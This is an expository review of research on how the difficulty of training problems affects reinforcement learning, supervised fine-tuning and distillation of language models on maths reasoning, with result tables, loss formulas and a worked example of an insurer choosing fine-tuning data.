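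The slowdown isn't inevitable. *POPE*'s method adds versions of the hard problems that include the opening of a human-written solution, so the model sometimes reaches a correct answer and earns a reward. With this help, pass@1 on the original hard problems reached 13.98% even when the mixture included 1,000 easy problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrites unsolved problems as simpler variants, and reports that up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

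### When leaving out hard problems helped

In some experiments, models did better on hard problems when they were trained only on easier ones. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a short round of SFT, then used GRPO on either levels 1–3 of MATH or all five levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on level 4 and 14.9% on level 5 after GRPO on levels 1–3, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after GRPO on all five levels.

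The easier set was less than half the size of the full one, so Yadav and colleagues also trained a control model on an equally small random sample from all difficulty levels. This model did even worse than the one trained on the full set. The easier set's advantage therefore did not come simply from having fewer examples.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Those figures are simple averages over four subjects, and about two-thirds of the gap at level 4 comes from geometry, where the scores were 23.2% and 12.0%. The two models tied in number theory. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on levels 1–3 was only 1.4 points ahead on level 4 and 4.9 points behind on level 1.

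Two features of the training may also have made hard problems less useful than usual. GRPO compared only four answers per problem. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of four contains at least one correct answer about 19% of the time, compared with 56% for a group of 16. The training also capped answers at 768 tokens, which penalised long solutions.

The rewards covered format as well as correctness, so four wrong answers could still get different rewards if their format differed slightly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make the advantage from a tiny difference in format as large as one from a difference in correctness. Hard problems could therefore have produced many updates unrelated to solving them. This training set-up could explain at least part of the poor results, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to a limit on what small models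 can learn.

Training on even easier problems sometimes worked better still. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after GRPO on GSM8K's grade-school problems, compared with 39.4% after levels 1–3 of MATH and 39.0% after all levels. The GSM8K run also used a higher learning rate, two passes over the data instead of one, and a different reward, so we can't attribute its higher score to the easier problems alone.

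All these comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether a model does better on hard problems after training on easy ones than it did before. Yadav and colleagues conclude that GRPO doesn't reliably improve small models' performance on the hardest problems.

### Why medium difficulty worked best

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* does include the base model's scores. It sorts MATH problems into three groups, by whether the model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts, and trains on each group separately. The table gives average pass@1 over five maths tests.

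| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |
| Full set | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |

The paper's highlighted falls of 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points after hard training are relative to training on the full set. Relative to the base model, hard training raised the first model's average by 0.97 points and lowered the other two by 0.68 and 1.56. For the two Qwen models, then, most of the reported fall reflects gains that training on the full set produced and hard training did not.

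Training on medium problems beat training on the full set by less than a point in each case. That lead is uncertain because the paper gives two different averages for the smallest model after full training, 37.63 and 36.67. The advantage of medium over hard problems is much larger and more convincing.

Training on easy problems raised the average score of both Qwen models and lowered the DeepSeek model's by half a point. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, it raised the accuracy of all three models, from 30.65% to 33.04%, from 30.06% to 38.10%, and from 15.03% to 15.48%. These gains are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning on easy problems doesn't necessarily lower single-answer accuracy on hard ones. On AIME 2024, one model's score stayed the same, and the other two models' scores fell by only two problems and one problem out of 30.

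The paper also trained the smallest model on one problem at a time. Training on any of ten easy problems raised its MATH-500 score from 64.0% to between 65.0% and 68.6%. The effects of ten hard problems varied much more, with one raising the score to 71.4% and another lowering it to 48.0%. The model never earned a reward on three of the hard problems, and training on them hardly changed the score, as expected when every advantage is zero.

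A rare correct answer can do harm because GRPO gives it a large weight. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, whether the model reasoned well or guessed. On one geometry problem, the model earned a reward for writing only the number 40. Further training on that problem cut the model's average answer from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

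Wrong answer keys also cause harm. In one problem, the total cost of pills taken over 14 days is $574, but the key gives $41, the cost for a single day. GRPO would reward the model for making the same mistake.

Easy training made answers shorter too, and strengthened internal features associated with direct calculation, but it did not lower accuracy on OlympiadBench.

### What separates these results

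The studies use "easy" and "hard" for quite different problems, and measure different things.

| Study | Answers per problem in training | Hard training problems | Score | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16 | Rarely solved, but solvable after training | Pass@128 | Base model |
| *POPE* | 8 | Unsolved in 128 attempts | Pass@1 and pass@16 | Training on hard problems only |
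| Yadav and colleagues | 4 | MATH levels 4–5 | One answer at temperature zero | Training on all levels |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 8 | Unsolved in 8 attempts | Pass@1 | Training on the full set |

Hard problems are more useful when the model sometimes solves them during training. Nguyen and colleagues removed the problems that their trained model never solved and sampled larger groups of answers. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one correct answer, compared with 15% of groups of eight and 8% of groups of four. These two choices could explain why hard problems preserved coverage in their main experiment but contributed little in the others.

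The measured effect also depends on the score. Easy training can make a model more reliable at problems it already solves fairly often but cause it to lose its rarest solutions, which would raise pass@1 and lower pass@128. The gains on OlympiadBench in one study therefore don't contradict the lost coverage on the same test in another. The studies used different models, so we can't tell whether both changes would appear in the same model.

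Lost coverage matters most to a developer who plans more reinforcement learning. If a problem's pass rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one correct answer falls from 15% to under 2%. A user who reads only one answer would hardly notice the change, but the model would have far fewer chances to learn from that problem in later training.

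## How hard should the training examples be?

The best difficulty for supervised fine-tuning examples depends on the size of the training set and the capability of the base model. When Liu and colleagues varied the difficulty and number of training examples, fairly easy problems worked best in small training sets and harder ones in large sets. A more capable base model also did better when trained on harder problems.

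### Difficulty and data size

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted OpenMath problems into seven bands by the length of the reference solution. They drew training sets of eight sizes from each band, doubling from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They fine-tuned separate copies of two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each set for one pass. They averaged each copy's accuracy on three maths tests (MATH500, AIME 2024 and Minerva) and subtracted the base model's average.

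For a fixed number of training examples, accuracy rose with the difficulty of the examples, peaked in a middle band and then fell. The peak moved towards longer solutions as the training set grew. Adding examples from a single band raised accuracy until it levelled off, which happened sooner for easy bands. This fits the two-gap account, in which more data narrows the generalization gap but not the extrapolation gap.

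The best difficulty also rose with training set size when the researchers measured difficulty in other ways. The best examples had a base-model loss of 0.6–0.8 in small sets and 1.2–1.4 in large ones. When difficulty was measured by how often a 72-billion-parameter model failed a problem, the best range was under 25% in small sets and 25–50% in large ones, so even with plenty of data, the larger model usually solved the best problems. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.2-3B on OpenMath and for the smaller Qwen model on science questions.

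The 7-billion-parameter model gained from a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. An iGSM experiment tested the effect of ability at a fixed model size. It used two copies of one model, one first trained on problems with 2 to 6 operations and the other on problems with 2 to 8. The second copy did best with harder fine-tuning problems than the first did, so prior training alone was enough to change which difficulty worked best.

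Developers often filter a collection instead of choosing one difficulty band from it. Liu and colleagues tested filtering on OpenR1-Math, a set of 94,000 maths problems, by removing either the longest or the shortest 10% of solutions. Removing the longest raised MATH500 accuracy when the training set was small, and removing the shortest raised it when the set was large. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which examples to filter out.

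They also split three collections into equal thirds by solution length and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each third.

| Training collection | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000) | MATH500 | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000) | MATH500 | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000) | MMLU | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

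Data size can't explain the differences between these rows. OpenMath's thirds are about twice as large as OpenR1-Math's. If size were the explanation, training on harder problems should have worked better on OpenMath, but the easy third came first. "Easy" is relative to each collection, and the easy third of one may be as hard as the middle third of another. Some of the differences are also small. On MATH500, the 1.6-point gap between OpenMath's easy and medium thirds is eight problems.

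### Unequal amounts of text

Training sets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. If solutions average the midpoint of their band, 1,000 examples from the longest band contain about 18 million tokens, and 1,000 from the 1,000-to-4,000-token band contain about 2.5 million. This makes the small-set result more convincing, because training on easier problems worked better with much less text, but it makes the large-set result less convincing, because harder problems may have worked better partly because they supplied more text.

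*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) avoids this imbalance by splitting a maths collection by difficulty, with about half the tokens on each side, and capping both halves at 133.9 million tokens. The pretraining runs used a 150-million-parameter model and mixed problems from this collection with other maths text. The best mix contained a larger share of the collection when its problems came from the harder half. Difficulty therefore mattered even with equal amounts of text, at least in pretraining. But if hard problems have longer solutions, a comparison can't equalise both the amount of text and the number of problems.

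Solution length may also be useful in itself for choosing training examples. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which describes developing a model through many comparison runs, reports that choosing maths examples by solution length worked better than choosing them by difficulty alone.

The number of updates also varied, from about 16 for Liu and colleagues' smallest training sets to about 2,000 for their largest, because they trained for a single pass in batches of 64 examples. A small set of hard problems may have done badly because the model received so few updates, not because the set had too few different problems. Training on the small set for many passes would help separate these explanations.

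### Unfamiliar solutions take longer to learn

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* that longer training changed which solutions worked best. They kept the problems the same and varied the solutions. Two larger models wrote answers to 12,000 competition maths problems. For each problem, the researchers picked the answer that was either most likely or least likely under the model to be trained.

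The table gives the score after training on unlikely solutions minus the score after training on likely ones, averaged over ten tests. A positive number means unlikely solutions worked better.

| Model size | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −8.5 | −7.8 |
| 3 billion | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| 4 billion | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| 7 billion | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| 8 billion | −4.0 | +1.5 |

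Training on likely solutions gave better results for every model after one pass through the data. After five passes, training on unlikely solutions was better on six of the ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter model and on nine for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest models couldn't learn from the unlikely solutions. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over.

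The larger models' gains are small, and each score is the best that any of up to 20 checkpoints got on the test itself, which inflates the scores on both sides of the comparison. The models also come from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them. The small models' losses are much larger and more consistent than these gains.

This result concerns how familiar a solution's wording and method are, not how hard the problem is, although both affect the base model's loss.

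### What happened in each difficulty tier

The real-data results from Liu and colleagues average over whole tests, so they can't show whether accuracy fell on hard items. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) report scores by difficulty tier in *LPDS*. They used the GSM-Symbolic templates and searched for versions of each question that were hard for a model. They measured a version's difficulty by comparing the model's internal activations on it with those on versions the model had answered correctly.

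They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on versions it had got wrong, split into three equal sets by difficulty. The test used different templates, and the tier columns include only test versions that the base model got wrong.

| Training versions | Full test | Low difficulty | Medium difficulty | High difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low difficulty | 72.9% | 78.2% | 60.2% | 36.8% |
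| Medium difficulty | 81.1% | 75.9% | 85.7% | 53.4% |
| High difficulty | 83.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Training on the hardest versions gave the best overall score and lowered the score on the easiest tier only slightly. But the base model scores zero in every tier by construction, so the results by tier can't show a drop from the base model.

The full-test column suggests that training also made the model fail questions it used to answer correctly. The base model failed 30.7% of the test. Training on the easiest versions fixed about 58% of those failures, which should have added about 18 points, but the overall score rose by only 3.6. The model must therefore have lost about 14 points on questions it had previously got right. By the same calculation, it lost about 10 points after medium training and 11 after hard training. Mondorf and colleagues don't report these losses or say how hard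 the affected questions were, and some of the changes may be chance. Even so, the results suggest that a training set can raise the average and every reported tier score while causing the model to fail many questions it used to get right.

### Mixing difficulties

If a mismatch in difficulty causes the loss, the simplest remedy is to train on several levels of difficulty at once. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately on three sets of 480,000 generated problems each, then tested it on a Hungarian school-leaving exam. The model scored 22% after training on grade-school problems, 59% after competition problems and 65% after an equal mixture of the two.

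Training on the mixture worked at least as well as training on the second set, even though the mixture contained half as many competition problems. The exam has only 33 problems, so the mixture's 6-point lead over competition problems alone could easily be due to chance. Its lead over grade-school problems is far too large to be due to chance.

The same study also gave more weight to problems with long solutions within a large set of grade-school problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose on test problems that needed many steps and stayed almost the same on short ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 72.8%, which understates the benefit for hard problems.

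Training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that a model gets better at everything in it. *SoFT* (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on a blend of reasoning tasks. Ordinary SFT improved their science score but lowered their scores on maths and on a programming test by more than nine points each. These results compare subjects rather than difficulty levels, but an evaluator should check a mixed-difficulty run for similar losses at each level.

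Training on a range of easy levels may not be enough either. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, a study of training order, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on a range of easier generated problems and tested them on harder ones. SFT sometimes left accuracy on the harder problems below the base model's. This happened on word problems that combine many quantities (trained on levels 2 to 10, tested on levels 11 to 19) and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth.

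In the iGSM experiment, each copy of the model trained on a single level, so narrow training might have caused the drop in accuracy. Here, accuracy fell even though training covered several levels, but the style of the training solutions could still be responsible. GRPO generally raised accuracy on the harder problems when the model had some initial ability. For example, Llama-3.2-3B went from 15% to 94% on the level 11 word problems.

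### Starting easy and getting harder

Curriculum learning presents training examples in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Mordig and colleagues compared five schedules, including random order, easy to hard and hard to easy, and gave each the same number of updates. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters with SFT and with reinforcement learning. No schedule was consistently better than random order on harder unseen problems. They measured only final accuracy, so a curriculum might still help a model learn faster.

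In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) found that the best order of training examples depended on the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with three schedules, using the same amount of data for each. The "half-random" schedule follows the easy-to-hard order but replaces half the examples at each stage with random ones.

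| Task | Test items | Easy to hard | Half-random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM | 200 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 200 | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Their explanation starts from the last stage of a curriculum, when the model trains only on the hardest examples. If training on these also helps with easier ones, the model keeps its earlier gains. If not, it needs to keep practising the easier ones. To measure this, they define the relative transfer from difficulty level $j$ to level $i$ as

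$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on level $i$. A value of 1 means that a small update on level $j$ reduces the loss on level $i$ as much as training on level $i$ directly. A negative value means that the update increases that loss. Transfer from hard to easy was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for iGSM and programming, which matches the results in the table.

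Ding and Ye then adjusted the mix every 25 updates according to this measure. Accuracy rose to 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on iGSM and 61.9% on programming. With 200 test items, the gains over the best fixed schedule are only about eight problems on iGSM and two on programming, so they are weak evidence.

A developer could use the same formula in the other direction, with $j$ as the easy training tier and $i$ as the hard test tier. A negative value would suggest, before a full training run, that training on the easy tier will lower scores on the hard one. Nobody appears to have tested this use. The formula also describes only one small step, so the relationship could change during training.

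Other results favour staged training. For two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, *Learning What to Learn* (2026) got the best average pass@8 from SFT on medium problems followed by hard ones, and the smallest improvement from hard problems alone. In *LLM Complexity* (2026), an easy-to-hard schedule built on the paper's own difficulty measure gave higher average accuracy than random order over three seeds. *Level Up* (2026) cites earlier findings that curricula help mainly when data are scarce or noisy, which would fit the lack of benefit Mordig and colleagues saw on clean, generated problems.

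How far the difficulty rises may also matter. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) studied this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems. They grouped the problems into bands by how many of the current model's eight answers to each were correct, and moved to a harder band when progress stopped.

| Training | Mean accuracy over three seeds |
|---|---|
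| All problems | 64.4% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Medium problems throughout (3–5 of 8 correct) | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard problems (2–4 of 8) | 65.9% |
| Staged, one band further (1–3 of 8) | 64.1% |

Accuracy fell after the last step in all three runs. The differences are only one or two points and come from one small model and one dataset. Reinforcement learning also responds to difficulty differently from SFT.

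Difficulty labels also went out of date quickly in the study. By the end of an ordinary GRPO run, only 21% of the problems that started in the medium band were still there, so a developer who trains in stages should measure difficulty again between stages. *DeReason* (2026) changes the training method between stages, using easy examples for SFT and hard ones for reinforcement learning.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

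Another approach keeps the examples and changes how much each token counts, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) did in the iGSM experiment. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced the method. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the losses for SFT and DFT are

$$\text{SFT: } -\log q \qquad\qquad \text{DFT: } -\bar q \,\log q,$$

where $\bar q$ has the same value as $q$ but counts as a constant when the training program calculates the update.

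A language model scores every possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If $q$ is the probability of the correct token, SFT raises that token's score in proportion to $1-q$, and DFT raises it in proportion to $q(1-q)$.

| Probability of the correct token | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT's updates are strongest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Hard solutions probably contain more of these tokens, and fitting them may change the model a great deal when there are few examples. DFT gives them almost no weight, which helps explain why its results depended less on difficulty in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

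The same weighting limits what DFT can teach. If the model gives the decisive step in a solution a probability of 0.01, DFT barely raises that probability. In *PriFT* (2026), tokens that started out likely quickly rose to near certainty under DFT, while many unlikely ones stayed near zero. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token in the data. These results fit the finding that DFT stops improving sooner than SFT as the training set grows.

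DFT is therefore better suited to training sets that are too hard than to ones that are too easy. On easy solutions, where most tokens already have a high probability, DFT updates the model in nearly the same way as SFT, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the drop in scores on hard problems after easy training. The published DFT results don't give scores by difficulty tier.

### Having a teacher grade the student's answers

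On-policy distillation avoids fixed solutions altogether. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer to each problem. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)},$$

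where $t$ runs over the positions in the student's answer and $v$ over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token 0.9, training makes it more likely, and if the teacher gives it 0.1, less likely.

This method needs no answer key, and the student gets feedback on the text it writes, including its mistakes. Unlike with GRPO, the student can learn from problems it always or never solves, because the teacher's probabilities still differ from its own.

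In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that the difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. They trained student models on 25,000 problems that the teacher model had solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it had never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. Average accuracy on six maths tests was nearly the same for all three sets. Even grade-school problems gave over 80% as much improvement as the random set.

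They also tried training only on problems that the student solved in all four attempts. Average scores stayed within 0.2 points of those from training without a filter. On the hardest test, accuracy was 4.0% instead of 4.7% for one student and 8.0% instead of 8.7% for the other. Leaving those problems out instead raised the averages by about half a point.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation*, found a larger effect of difficulty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single problem. Training on the full set of 17,000 problems raised the student's average accuracy on six maths tests from 42.4% to 53.7%.

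| Single training problem | Average accuracy (range over eight problems) |
|---|---|
| Easy | 48.0–49.3% |
| Medium | 49.3–50.5% |
| Hard | 50.2–51.7% |

Hard problems apparently worked better because they led the student to write longer answers. When the researchers cut off all answers at the same length, the advantage of one hard problem over an easy one shrank from 3.9 points to 0.5. Answer length may also explain why difficulty mattered so little in the other study, where even the easy set of 25,000 problems may have produced plenty of long answers. With eight hard problems, the student scored 53.6% on Hou and colleagues' validation tests, compared with 53.7% with the full set.

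Training on any one of the eight easy problems still raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard test, from 31.7% to between 39% and 43%. This is the clearest case here of training on easy problems improving accuracy on hard ones over the base model, although the student had already learned long reasoning from an earlier, stronger model.

The method requires a better model to act as the teacher, and access to its token probabilities. Li and colleagues also found that broad improvement depended on the teacher and student starting from the same original model. With an unrelated teacher, one student hardly improved on problems that required long chains of reasoning, even though that teacher was stronger than the related one. A teacher can also pass on its weaknesses. One teacher that was good at maths but worse than the student at science lowered the student's science score, even when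 all the training problems were about maths.

### Choosing a training set for one task

Liu and colleagues write that finding the best difficulty efficiently is an open problem. For now, a developer can compare a few options directly. Suppose an insurer wants a 7-billion-parameter model to calculate payments on home-insurance claims. The insurer has a large archive of settled claims with written calculations, and can train on at most 8,000 of them.

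To describe its target task, the insurer runs several other models on a sample of recent claims and sorts the claims by how often those models fail. It finds that 50% are easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, and sets aside 500 test claims from each tier. Good evidence supports measuring difficulty from models' answers instead of human impressions, and excluding the base model's answers from that measure. Using three tiers is a judgment call that gives up some detail for more reliable scores.

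The insurer should also check whether the tiers differ in subject. In the data that *DeReason* used, easy questions covered many subjects, while mathematics dominated the hardest levels. If nearly all the hard claims involve floods, comparing hard claims with easy ones also compares flood claims with other claims.

The pilot trains four copies of the base model: one on 8,000 easy claims, one on 8,000 medium claims, one on 8,000 hard claims and one on an equal mixture. The evidence supports using the full 8,000, because the best difficulty changes with the size of the training set. A pilot with 1,000 examples would probably make easy claims look better than they are at full scale.

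The insurer saves each model after several passes, because longer training can change which data work best. It also records the number of tokens in each training set. If calculations average 300 tokens for easy claims and 1,500 for hard ones, the easy set contains 2.4 million tokens and the hard set 12 million. An extra run on 1,600 hard claims would use as much text as the easy set, but the insurer has to judge whether that run is worthwhile.

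If a tier has fewer than 8,000 examples, the insurer can train on sets of two or three smaller sizes and see whether scores on harder claims catch up as the sets grow. Extending that trend to the full size is a guess, since no one has shown a reliable way to do it on real data.

It helps to compare gains by tier. The table does this with invented numbers, given as percentage-point gains over the base model. The last column weights the tiers by their share of real claims.

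| Training claims | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +9 | +2 | −6 | +3.9 |
| Medium | +7 | +9 | +2 | +6.6 |
| Hard | +1 | +5 | +7 | +3.4 |
| Mixture | +7 | +7 | +5 | +6.6 |

Training on easy claims looks better than training on hard ones if only the weighted average is considered, but it makes the model worse at hard claims. With 500 claims per tier, and if about 15% of answers change, the margin of error for each change in score is about 3.4 points, so the 6-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

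Medium claims and the mixture have the same weighted gain. The insurer prefers the mixture because it is 3 points better on hard claims, which probably involve the largest payments. This preference is a judgment about the cost of mistakes and can't be decided by benchmark scores alone. The 3-point difference is also within the margin of error, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by several points, so the insurer trains both versions again with several random seeds and compares them on new claims.

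If every option had lowered accuracy on hard claims, the insurer could have kept the base model for those and used the fine-tuned one for the rest. It would then have needed to identify the hard claims before solving them. Language models are poor at judging how hard a problem is by reading it, so a visible feature such as the number of policy clauses involved might have been more reliable, but the insurer would have needed to test that on its own claims.
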